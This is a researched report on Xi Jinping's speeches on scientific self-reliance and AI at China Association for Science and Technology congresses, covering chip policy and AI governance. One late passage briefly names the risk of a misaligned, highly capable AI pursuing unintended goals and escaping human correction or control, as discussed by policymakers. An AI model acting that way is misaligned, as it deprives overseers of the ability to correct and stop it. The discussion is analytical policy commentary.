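# Xi Jinping's speeches on self-reliance and artificial intelligence at the national congresses of the China Association for Science and Technology

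## CAST, its national congresses and the joint openings with the academies

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the Chinese Communist Party's link to the country's scientists and engineers. Its members are learned societies, and it has branches down to the county and village level. About every five years it holds a national congress, which chooses its leaders and approves its plans. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, spoke at the opening of the three most recent congresses, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. CAST held each of these openings jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), whose members, called academicians, hold the highest academic title in Chinese science.

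The speeches are about how China should develop its own technology and, in places, about artificial intelligence. Their importance depends on what kind of body CAST is and what a general secretary's speech at such a meeting obliges people to do.

### A mass organisation under the Party

CAST was formed in September 1958, when a federation of specialist scientific societies merged with an association for popularising science. Both had existed since 1950, and CAST still does the work of both. According to *中国科协发展的回顾与思考*, a history of CAST by Wang Chunfa (2016), one of its secretaries, the Great Leap Forward, the mass campaign of 1958, led the two bodies to take on each other's work. The federation's scholars had started popularising science, and the popularisers had started organising research by the masses.

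CAST's place in the political system took decades to settle. In its early years it answered to the state's science commission, and the Cultural Revolution halted its work until the late 1970s. In December 1979 the Party's Central Committee defined it as a mass organisation of scientists under Party leadership. The trade unions, the Communist Youth League and the women's federation are also mass organisations, each connecting the Party with one part of society. During the government restructuring of 1993 the leadership rejected a proposal to change who supervised CAST, and by 1995 CAST reported directly to the Party's Central Secretariat, which handles the top leadership's daily business. The head of CAST's internal Party group soon held the rank of minister.

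CAST is not part of the state administration, but under its charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), which the 2026 congress has since amended, the Communist Party group "plays the leading role" and makes sure that Party policy takes effect. The charter lists state appropriations first among CAST's sources of income, ahead of grants, donations and membership fees. Wang, writing from inside, concedes that CAST was never only a self-governing club for scientists. In English, CAST's *About Us* web page calls it a "non-governmental organization", which can mislead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) more accurately describes it as run by the Communist Party, in the introduction to *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget*, CSET's translation of a Chinese document.

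Individual scientists, such as chemists or agronomists, join a society, which in turn joins CAST. CAST admits a national society only if it has at least 1,000 individual members, full-time staff and a functioning Party organisation. A member society must carry out CAST's resolutions and cannot leave without the approval of CAST's standing committee. CAST counts 210 national member societies. At the end of 2015, when there were 207, Wang put the individual membership of the national and provincial societies at 13.63 million.

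CAST also has local associations, one for each province, city and county. Each is guided by the CAST body above it but led by the Party committee of its own area, so an instruction from Beijing can reach it by two routes. Below these are associations in universities, hospitals, companies and villages. Wang counted 23,929 in companies and 110,476 rural technical associations. A few are in unexpected places, such as a Beijing secondary school whose association is run by a delegate to the 2026 congress. In an interview with *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报, 2026), he was described as organising holiday workshops there on science and technology for teachers of all subjects from 30 affiliated schools.

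### How CAST differs from a ministry, a funding agency and the academies

The Ministry of Science and Technology is a government department that makes policy and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. CAST has no authority to make policy, though the government assigns it work. Its societies assess research, certify engineers, draft technical standards and nominate candidates for national prizes. Since the 2000s CAST has also run the office of the national campaign for public scientific literacy, which Wang regards as an important government function that the whole CAST system took over in full.

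CAST funds research on a much smaller scale than the National Natural Science Foundation, the state's main source of grants for basic research. In a notice to its societies, CAST (2024) offered 310 researchers aged 32 or under 100,000 yuan a year each for three years, with the societies to fund about 400 others at the same rate or higher. CAST's own share comes to 31 million yuan a year, a little over four million US dollars, for the whole country. The scheme is meant to support promising researchers early in their careers and is far too small to fund a semiconductor programme.

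The academies are more closely related to CAST and easier to confuse with it. CAS runs research institutes and elects academicians, while CAE elects leading engineers and advises the government. In his 2026 speech, which the *Hubei Daily* (湖北日报, 2026) printed in full, Xi called the two academies the country's highest academic institutions in science and engineering. He asked them to act as part of the nation's strategic scientific force and as its think tank. He described CAST as a bridge between the Party and government on one side and scientists on the other, with four duties: to serve scientists, innovation-driven development, public scientific literacy, and sound decision-making by the Party and government. These "four services" are a standing formula that Xi also used in 2021.

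CAST and the academies have many people in common. Wang Guangqian, a hydraulic engineer whom CAST's national committee elected chairman in July 2026, is also an academician of CAS.

### What a national congress does

Under the charter, the congress meets every five years, though CAST may bring it forward or postpone it. Delegates review the outgoing leadership's work report, amend the charter, set CAST's tasks for the years ahead and elect a national committee. That committee elects a chairman, vice-chairmen and a standing committee, which approves a secretariat to run daily business.

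The 2021 congress had 1,389 delegates in 49 delegations, who elected a committee of 390, according to CAST's summary for its own branches, *中国科协第十次全国代表大会精神传达提纲* (2021). The 2026 congress elected a committee of 348, as Gao Yali (2026) reported in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*.

The first secretary, He Junke, manages CAST's daily work, rather than the chairman, Wang Guangqian. He Junke is also secretary of CAST's Party group. CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026) records that He Junke was appointed on the same day Wang was elected. Wang belongs to the China Democratic League, according to *王光謙當選中國科協主席* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The League is one of eight small legal parties that accept Communist leadership.

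Xi speaks only on the first morning of the congress. In 2026 the CAST delegates met again on 8 July, after the joint opening, for a separate session. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, addressed them on behalf of the Central Committee, according to 中国教育报's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026), and Wan Gang, the outgoing chairman, delivered the work report. Two days later the delegates voted on the new committee and passed resolutions on the report, the charter amendments and a plan for 2026–2030. In 2021 the delegates heard Xi in the morning and Premier Li Keqiang in the afternoon, and finished on the third day.

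This timetable makes it harder to trace a leader's influence. The charter of 30 May 2021 commits CAST to "consciously fulfil the mission" of high-level scientific self-reliance. Xi had used the identical Chinese phrase two days earlier, about national laboratories, research universities and leading technology companies. Shared drafting, or shared borrowing from earlier Party texts, seems at least as likely as copying from his speech. The congress had a draft of the charter on its agenda, along with a draft five-year plan that ran to 12,000 characters in its final form, and such documents take longer than two days to write.

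### The three joint openings

CAST's national congress meets less often than the academicians' conferences, the general assemblies of the two academies' members, which are held roughly every two years. The meetings coincided in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Between the joint openings of 2016 and 2026, CAST went from its 9th congress to its 11th, while CAS went from its 18th conference to its 22nd and CAE from its 13th to its 18th.

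| Date | CAST congress | Academicians' conferences | Other meeting sharing the opening | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2016 | 9th | 18th CAS, 13th CAE | National Science and Technology Innovation Conference | about 4,000 |
| 28 May 2021 | 10th | 20th CAS, 15th CAE | none | about 3,000 |
| 8 July 2026 | 11th | 22nd CAS, 18th CAE | national science and technology award conference | about 4,300 |

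Xi also addressed the academicians in 2018 and 2024, when no CAST congress met. The three speeches at CAST congresses are therefore part of a longer series, and a change in wording between 2016 and 2021, for example, may have first appeared in the 2018 speech.

Without a joint opening, many of the same people would have to sit through two ceremonies, and the general secretary would have to give two speeches on one subject within days. A joint opening also brings in people who are not scientists, who in 2026 included the heads of central Party, government and military departments and officials responsible for the provinces. Guo Huadong, a CAS academician at the 2016 opening, told Zhejiang Online (浙江在线) that the gathering of policymakers, managers, researchers and technology entrepreneurs was on an unprecedented scale.

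Top leaders had attended CAST congresses long before that. According to Wang Chunfa, Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, spoke at three in a row, in 1991, 1996 and 2001. Hu Jintao attended in 2006 but left the address to a colleague. Xi, then vice-president, spoke for the Central Committee in 2011.

### What a general secretary's speech counts for

Xi said in 2026 that he had attended and spoken whenever the academicians' conferences or CAST's congress had met in recent years, and that his purpose was to mobilise the whole Party and the whole of society to support science and encourage innovation. He then told Party committees and governments at every level to put science high on their agendas. Only one sentence of the speech, the one containing the four services, was devoted to CAST. Cai Qi gave CAST more detailed instructions at the delegates' own session.

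A speech of this kind gets its force from the Party's chain of command. The general secretary states the leadership's priorities in carefully chosen words, and officials whose careers depend on the Party must show that they have absorbed those words and are acting on them. The speech is not law, so it creates no offence and allots no money, and a citizen could not take anyone to court for ignoring it.

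At the July 2026 opening, Premier Li Qiang, who was chairing, told those present to study Xi's speech and resolutely carry it out. Three days later Wang Guangqian, the new chairman, called studying it the national committee's "first political task", in remarks that Zhang Lu (2026) reported in *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席*. He added that CAST's services should follow wherever the Party directs its central work. At an enlarged meeting on 13 July, CAST's Party group instructed CAST bodies at all levels to treat study of the speech as an important political task "for now and for some time to come" and to measure their work against its requirements, according to Gao Yali's report, *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作* (2026).

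After that, the wording appears in routine paperwork. Chinese official documents usually open by citing the authorities they rest on, often including the "spirit" (精神) of a recent meeting, meaning the main points its leading speaker laid down. The 2024 notice about grants for young researchers cites the spirit of that June's national science conference, at which Xi had spoken. Another notice from the same summer also cites it. In that notice, CAST (2024) and its partners, 21 departments in all, announced the annual National Science Popularisation Day and told organisers to publicise Xi's statements on self-reliance.

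Such citations are good evidence that a speech has standing, but weak evidence that it changed anything. The grant scheme was in its tenth round in 2024, and Wang had already listed it among CAST's achievements in the spring of 2016, before the first joint opening. Popularisation Day goes back to 2003. In both cases CAST attached the newest speech to something it was already doing. A programme that first appears after a speech, or an old one whose budget or selection rules change to match it, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

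## What the speeches say about scientific self-reliance

In 2016 Xi's main term for building technology at home was "independent innovation" (自主创新). By 2021 it was 科技自立自强, literally standing on one's own feet and being strong in science and technology, shortened here to "self-reliance". Two other terms came in with it. A "chokepoint" technology (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") is one that China needs and that a foreign supplier or government can withhold. Under the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the state concentrates public and private resources on chosen technical goals within a market economy.

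| Times Xi used the term | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent innovation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-reliance | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Chokepoint | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New whole-nation system | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 speech is only about half as long as the other two, which accounts for some of the drop in the last column.

### 2016: independent innovation

Xi began by saying that China had missed one scientific revolution after another and had sunk from a world power to a semi-colony. In the 2016 speech, he said the country was once more an influential scientific power, but its scientific base was weak, it produced too little original work, and others still controlled its core technologies in key fields. He gave examples from mining and medicine but did not mention computer chips. The world's most advanced mining reached depths of 2,500 to 4,000 metres, he said, while most Chinese mining stopped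 short of 500. Foreign companies held most of the Chinese market for many important patented drugs. China also imported most of its advanced medical equipment, which Xi gave as one reason why treatment was expensive.

His targets came from a strategy outline that the Party and government had issued that month. China was to become one of the world's "innovative countries" by 2020, one of the leading ones by 2030, and a world power in science and technology by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The outline also set targets for research and development (R&D) spending of 2.5% of GDP by 2020 and 2.8% by 2030.

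Xi wanted national laboratories, each built around a goal set by the state and drawing on the strongest existing research groups. He called the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks China's greatest advantage, and asked for a new way of using it in a market economy. He also wanted officials to interfere less. He complained of department heads who made decisions on a whim and of experts who watched officials' faces before giving advice. He said lead scientists should have more say over their technical approach, funding and other resources.

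These demands conflict, since a state that picks the goals and concentrates the money will be tempted to direct the work as well. Xi's answer was to have government departments handle strategy, planning, policy and services, and to let scientists choose the method.

Funding rules changed quickly. Premier Li Keqiang told the same delegates that researchers complained of spending a third of the year filling in forms. Two days later the State Council, citing the conference, let institutions move money between most budget lines. It also raised the ceiling on performance pay from 5% to 20% of a project's direct costs, excluding equipment. Officials must have been drafting these rules before Xi spoke, so his speech probably announced the reform rather than caused it.

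### From independent innovation to self-reliance

Xi's language changed over several years. In May 2018 he told the academicians that China could not count on buying core technologies when it needed them. He repeated his 2016 complaint that others controlled these technologies, and this time he listed high-end chips, machine tools and basic software among the bottlenecks. Stanford's DigiChina project translated the speech in 2021 under the title *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*. In the speech, Xi used the term "independent innovation" alongside 自力更生, an older phrase for self-reliance familiar from the Mao era.

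Over the same years, the United States made it harder for China to buy technology. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, notes that when Xi spoke in 2018, the Trump administration was increasingly willing to interfere with Chinese access to key components. Washington put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and restricted its supply of chips in 2020, according to AZR (2026), an online tracker of China's chip industry.

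In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee met to approve proposals for the next five-year plan. In its communiqué, the committee called self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" (战略支撑) of national development. Zhang Zhihao (2020) used the translation "strategic pillar" in *Planners envision innovation as key in science, technology development*. Seven months later Xi repeated the committee's description to the CAST delegates and credited it to that meeting.

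American pressure is the most likely reason for the new term, though Xi never said so at the congress. He mentioned unilateralism and protectionism, but not the United States or export controls. He had already complained of foreign control over core technologies three years before the United States blacklisted Huawei. The controls seem to have turned an old worry about being behind into one about losing access to foreign technology.

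### 2021: chokepoints and the new whole-nation system

In 2016 Xi presented science largely as a new source of growth for an economy that could no longer rely on cheap labour and resources. In his May 2021 speech he called technological innovation the main battlefield of international strategic rivalry. He still criticised China's own research, saying that original innovation was weak and research spending yielded too little.

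The goal was now to reach the front rank of innovative countries by 2035, a date Xi attributed to the 2017 Party congress. The 2016 outline had used the identical phrase with the date 2030. Xi did not mention the five-year delay.

Xi gave two lists of technologies. The first, for urgent work, covered oil and gas, basic raw materials, high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds, scientific instruments, chemical agents, medicines, vaccines and medical equipment. The second, for longer-term projects in frontier fields, included artificial intelligence, quantum information and, again, integrated circuits. The urgent list is much wider than American export controls could explain. It includes seeds and oil because China would be in trouble if any supplier stopped selling them.

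Xi included basic research in this plan as a remedy for chokepoints. Engineers who copy a product without understanding why it works get stuck when they need to improve it or make it another way. Xi therefore asked scientists to work out the theory and technical principles behind chokepoint technologies, and promised more public money for basic research and tax breaks for companies that funded it.

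Under the new whole-nation system, the state would organise large projects that were too slow and risky for companies to take on alone. Xi said government, market and society should be "twisted into one rope". He also said that the market should keep the decisive role in allocating resources, and that companies should set research problems for universities and institutes to help solve. He did not explain who decides what to fund when state priorities and market demand conflict.

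Xi backed two kinds of open competition for choosing who does the work. In the first (揭榜挂帅), an agency publishes a problem and whoever can show the ability to solve it takes charge, regardless of seniority. In the second, "horse racing" (赛马), several teams work on the same problem at once. In February 2020 remarks urging research on Covid vaccines and drugs, collected in *习近平论科技创新（2020年）*, Xi recalled having already proposed the first method in 2016. It is not in his 2016 CAST speech, so he must have raised it elsewhere.

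As he had in 2016, Xi promised lead scientists more control over their technical approach and funds. This time he also promised lump-sum budgets, and he recalled a 1961 rule that guaranteed scientists five days a week for research.

### 2026: more money and familiar faults

Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) gives the goal as becoming a leading country in science and technology by 2035. The Chinese term is 科技强国, a scientific power. In 2016 Xi set 2049 as the date for becoming a *world* scientific power (世界科技强国). Either the leadership has brought its final target forward by 14 years, or it dropped "world" because the 2035 goal is less ambitious. Xi did not say which.

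Xi said China should organise its research more systematically, bring research and industry closer together, develop young scientists, spend more effectively, reform how it evaluates research, and govern the ethics and safety of new technology.

Xi reported that R&D spending had grown by an average of 10% a year over the previous five-year plan and reached 2.8% of GDP in 2025. That put China above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. It also met the 2016 outline's target for 2030 five years early.

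In the *Hubei Daily*'s text, Xi bluntly criticized wasted research funds, duplicated projects, and corruption in project applications and equipment purchases. He said original innovation was still inadequate in some fields and too few results reached the market. He told regions to stop blindly chasing fashionable fields and competing to do the same thing.

Xi has made some of these complaints before. In 2016 he criticised the habit of rushing into a field all at once and patching together oversized projects, and in 2018 he said that resources were scattered and duplicated. Since he has repeated such criticism for ten years, his earlier instructions have probably not worked well. The system may also encourage these faults, because once Xi has named priority fields, officials have a reason to start programmes in them even if their province has no particular strength in chips or robots.

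His remedy in 2026 leaned towards control. He called for more organised research, closer inspection of projects and stronger central Party leadership over science. He offered young researchers long-term, stable support, but did not repeat his 2016 and 2021 promise to give lead scientists more power over their methods and funding.

### Self-reliance and foreign cooperation

In these speeches, Xi pairs self-reliance with international cooperation. In 2016 he said that science belongs to the world and called for cooperation at a higher level. He was most explicit in 2018, when he described independent innovation as innovation in an open environment and ruled out working behind closed doors. In 2021 he devoted one of his five main points to openness, calling for joint research on climate and health, international projects started by China, and a research fund open to scientists worldwide.

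In 2026 Xi said less about international cooperation. He welcomed the foreign scientists in the hall, and nine foreign experts received awards, but he made no call for joint research with other countries. He told institutions to use a "window" in the global movement of talent to recruit promising young researchers from abroad, and he wanted China to have more influence over international rules. Xi still welcomes foreign knowledge on these terms, especially when the people who have it move to China, but he wants to end dependence on foreign suppliers for things that China cannot do without.

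### The test of AI chips

High-end chips were on the urgent list in 2021, and AI developers need them in enormous numbers. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has filled a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with its own chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares the site with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

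Epoch AI counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site, estimated from the count how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an American chip that first shipped in 2022, or about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

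Horinger is less self-reliant than it looks. Nearly all its chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production plans cites a teardown of one that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, that figure could stay near 1% through 2028.

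The news is better for Huawei's newer Ascend 950, which depends much more on Chinese factories. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Ascend 950s already handle substantial user traffic. Over a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds. Ye Xiaodan reported in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) that DeepSeek said its business had proved that the new generation of domestic chips can serve AI models to the highest standard.

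Much of the speed comes from software. The system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), so the chips had little left to compute. DeepSeek's figures do not show what share of its traffic runs on Huawei hardware, and the same code supports Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek was describing inference, which means running a finished model. Training a new one is harder to move to Chinese chips. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told the newspaper that moving inference to domestic chips would free high-end computing power to develop the next generation of models. That would be a gain, but he assumes that the best hardware is still scarce. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get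 them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Some Chinese companies are committing themselves to domestic chips on a large scale. Z.ai, an AI developer under American sanctions, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). In September, Huawei put off selling its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The obstacle is manufacturing, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030.

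## What the speeches say about artificial intelligence and its risks

Xi did not use the term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) in his 2016 speech. He used it three times in 2021 and six times in 2026. He also came to say more about risk. In 2016 he gave research ethics part of one sentence, and in 2026 he made the ethics and safety of new technology one of his six main points.

### Counting the mentions

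| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of speech in Chinese characters (approximate) | 10,000 | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| Uses of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Other uses of "intelligent" (智能) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Length of main passage on technology's risks (approximate) | none | 135 | 290 |

Xi mentioned AI about once in every 2,600 characters in 2021 and once in every 650 in 2026, four times as often. The rise in frequency is steeper than the rise in the raw count because the last speech is so short.

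These counts are very small, though. Three of the six mentions in 2026 are in lists of research fields, and leaving AI out of one list in 2021 would have cut that year's count by a third. Counting mentions also misses references to AI under other names. The strategy outline of May 2016 called for research into "human-like intelligence" (类人智能), so the leadership was interested in the subject before Xi named it at a CAST congress.

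The number of mentions shows that AI had become a standard topic in a Chinese leader's speeches to scientists, but it is little guide to Xi's attitude towards AI. All three mentions in 2021 were favourable, while in 2026 four were favourable and two concerned risk.

### From factory robots to a national project

In the 2016 speech, Xi discussed machine intelligence mostly in relation to manufacturing. He said that big data, cloud computing and the mobile internet were merging with robots and intelligent manufacturing, and he expected a great leap in labour productivity. He also said that research mapping the connections in the brain would help doctors treat brain disease and guide the development of "intelligent technology".

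Xi had used some of this language before. In his June 2014 address to the academicians, he described information technology, biotechnology, new materials and new energy as spreading into almost every field and setting off a collective revolution that was "green, intelligent and ubiquitous". He repeated the passage almost unchanged in 2016.

By 2021 Xi was listing AI among China's recent successes, alongside 5G networks and consumer drones. In that year's speech he said that Chinese image and speech recognition were among the best in the world. He then said that AI and information technology were extending what people could perceive and know, and that humanity was entering an age in which people, machines and things would all be intelligently connected. Later in the speech he put AI first among the nine frontier fields on his list for long-term projects.

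AI is the only technology that Xi described in any detail in his 2026 speech. He said that its key ingredients were data, computing power and algorithms, and that it rested on advances in neuroscience, cognitive science, computational science and mathematics. He also said that intelligent technologies were making "collective" breakthroughs and spreading widely. In 2014 and 2016 he had used the same terms for several groups of technologies, but in 2026 he used them only for AI.

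Xi's description of AI is very general. He did not mention language models, chatbots or any Chinese AI company, though by then these were what most people meant by AI. AI had become his main example of why China had to hurry. Immediately after describing it, he said that the situation was pressing and called for faster progress towards self-reliance.

He also gave AI a place in the state's research programme. The government was to plan major engineering and research projects in three groups of fields: "frontier", "key" and "strategic". AI came first in the frontier group, with quantum technology and the life sciences. The key group included chips and advanced manufacturing, and the strategic group covered the deep sea, space and the deep earth. Xi set no budget or target for any of them.

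Xi called for the use of AI in scientific research in a single clause, at the end of a sentence about scientific instruments, data and journals, which he wanted China to be able to provide for itself. The placement suggests that he regarded AI as basic laboratory equipment, for which China should not have to rely on other countries.

### How risk entered the speeches

Xi's only reference to ethics in the 2016 speech was a call to promote "academic morality and research ethics". The phrase appears in a sentence about creating a good academic environment, so he probably meant how researchers behave rather than what their inventions might do. He also listed growing risks to the country, including to its cybersecurity and biosecurity, but he offered more and better technology as the remedy.

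Five years later, in 2021, he called technology a sharp tool for development that "may also become a source of risks". He asked officials to anticipate risks to society, ethical challenges and conflicts between rules. He also asked them to improve the laws, the regulatory framework and the rules for ethics review, in which a committee examines research for ethical problems. He did not mention AI here. The only science he linked to an ethical problem was biology, where researchers were moving from understanding life to designing it.

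In 2026 AI was the leading example. According to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, Xi said that as AI and other frontier technologies developed and spread faster, their "double-edged sword" effect was "becoming increasingly apparent". He then gave a list of tasks:

- improve policies, laws and norms, and involve many parties in governance
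- set clear ethical standards and guidelines for AI, the life sciences and other key fields
- assess risks, monitor them, give early warning and respond to emergencies
- protect critical sites and facilities better
- take part in global governance and gain more say over international rules

Xi repeated two phrases he had paired in 2021, "conflicts between rules" and "ethical challenges", but dropped the earlier reference to ethics review. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response were new to the CAST speeches, and they resemble the way a government prepares for floods or epidemics. Such a system suits harms that give some warning and that officials can still contain once they notice them.

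In 2021 Xi discussed risk within his fourth point, which was about openness and China's role in governing science worldwide. In 2026 he gave risk its own point and made global governance one task within it. The share of the speech about risk rose from under 2% to about 7%.

*Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, describes a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The Chinese wording partly supports this, since "may become" in 2021 changed to "increasingly apparent" in 2026. But the image of a double-edged sword also implies benefits, and Xi did not name any accident or misuse. He did not say which agency should do the monitoring, by when, or what finding would count as an emergency.

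### Where the 2026 wording came from

Xi's addresses to the academicians between the CAST congresses do not show steadily growing concern about AI's risks. In the published part of his 2018 address, he put AI first in a list of new information technologies and wanted companies to combine it with the "real economy" of goods and services. He said nothing there about its risks. In June 2024 he again named AI three times, always as a growing industry or a frontier field. In *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, Xi (2024) called for a strong system of science governance and for technology that serves humanity, but did not discuss ethics or the dangers of AI.

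That silence shows the danger of reading too much into any one speech. AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reports that in May 2023, a year before the address, Xi chaired a meeting after which the Party warned of the risks of AI and called for tighter national security measures. He was evidently worried about AI by 2024 but chose not to talk about it to the scientists.

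In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert usually lectures and Xi then sets out policy. According to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He asked for ethical guidelines and for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. He gave much the same list in his speech to the CAST delegates fifteen months later, in 2026.

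ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judged that these remarks went further on safety than those at the previous AI session in 2018, and possibly further than anything else Xi had said. It also found them more specific than earlier policy, which had called in general terms for a system of AI safety supervision.

Safety was secondary at the session, however. The summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) begins with Xi's wish for superiority in AI and for better Chinese chips and software before turning to risk. Sinocism, another newsletter on Chinese politics, described the session as more bad news for Nvidia. Xi also called on the country to use AI to speed up scientific research, a call he repeated in the 2026 speech.

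### What "controllable" leaves open

In 2026 Xi told the delegates that technology should be 安全可控. The first word, 安全, can mean either safety (technology that does no harm by accident) or security (protection against enemies, spies and thieves). Xinhua's English report of the speech, which Botswana's Daily News reprinted, has "security and controllability", while China Daily had written "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2025. Xi's list of measures doesn't settle which he meant, because it includes both ethical guidelines, which are about safety in a broad sense, and guarding critical sites and facilities, which sounds more like security.

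"Controllable" (可控) is just as loose. In the 2021 speech, Xi applied it to core technologies that China should control independently, meaning that foreigners should not be able to withhold them. In 2024 he applied it to supply chains. An AI model that behaved badly could still meet this test by running on Chinese chips and software.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, makes a similar point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short commentaries from July 2026. She notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The political meaning remains relevant. In November 2025 Xi led another study session, on governing the internet. The introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concludes that he seems to see AI more as a help than a threat to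 the Party's control of online discussion.

Control can also mean that people can direct an AI system and stop it if they need to. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended, a problem they call misalignment, and that people might then be unable to correct it. Xi discussed neither possibility in any of the three CAST speeches, and he proposed no limit on how powerful AI systems should become or how fast China should develop them.

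Xi spoke more directly about AI's risks nine days after the 2026 speech, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July before foreign leaders and the UN secretary-general. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) records his demand that AI always remain under human control. In the Chinese text, he added that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their measures against "loss of control" (失控).

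According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati doubts that the mention settles what China's leaders fear. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models' design. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

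The conference chair's statement was more practical than Xi's speech. It asks leading AI companies to fit their large models with guardrails and to deploy their most advanced models safely. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it calls for clear limits on what they may decide and do, and for records that let people trace their actions. Details like these would give "controllable" a meaning that engineers could test, but Xi included none of them in his speech to the CAST delegates.

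Xi may have saved the phrase "loss of control" for Shanghai because the conference there was about AI, while the CAST speech had to cover all of Chinese science in under 4,000 characters. Or he may have meant the phrase mainly for foreigners. That explanation is weaker because, as Arcesati points out, Xi had already raised the danger in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

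### A change of mind or a condition of growth

Writing in the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the July speech to the scientists and the one in Shanghai. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly out of duty. Lu argues that Beijing could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China has to take up the concerns it shares with other countries if it wants to lead.

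Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi's speech to the scientists only partly fits Lu's argument. He said more about AI risk than he had at any earlier CAST congress, but he discussed it last.

The ethics passages can also be read as a condition for faster development. In the sixth point of the 2026 speech, Xi asked officials to "coordinate" development with security, and high-tech research with a high level of security. He did not say that either should give way. In Shanghai he compared AI to a legendary horse that China wanted to run both fast and steadily. A government that wants AI in every industry has good reason to prevent accidents and scandals, since they could turn the public against the technology.

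Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology research at Trivium China, comes closest to this view, though in a comment on the Shanghai speech. Schaefer writes that Xi's support for AI, especially open-source models, "goes hand in hand with his focus on stability". Schaefer expects China to compete hard in AI and tighten its rules, probably with more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

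The second reading fits the 2026 speech better as a whole. Xi made AI a priority for state projects before he discussed its dangers, and he asked for standards and monitoring without asking anyone to slow down. But this reading explains the timing less well. Xi also wanted rapid development in 2024, yet he did not mention the risks of AI in that year's address. The risks became more pressing over the next two years, plausibly because Chinese models had progressed, as Lu suggests.

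The two readings would lead to different decisions if a powerful Chinese model failed a safety test. A regulator who cared about safety for its own sake would hold the model back even if an American rival were about to overtake it. In his instructions to the scientists in July 2026, Xi did not say what a regulator should do in that situation.

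## How CAST turned the speeches into its work

Xi gave CAST few direct orders. He discussed it near the end of each speech, repeating the four services and adding something different each time.

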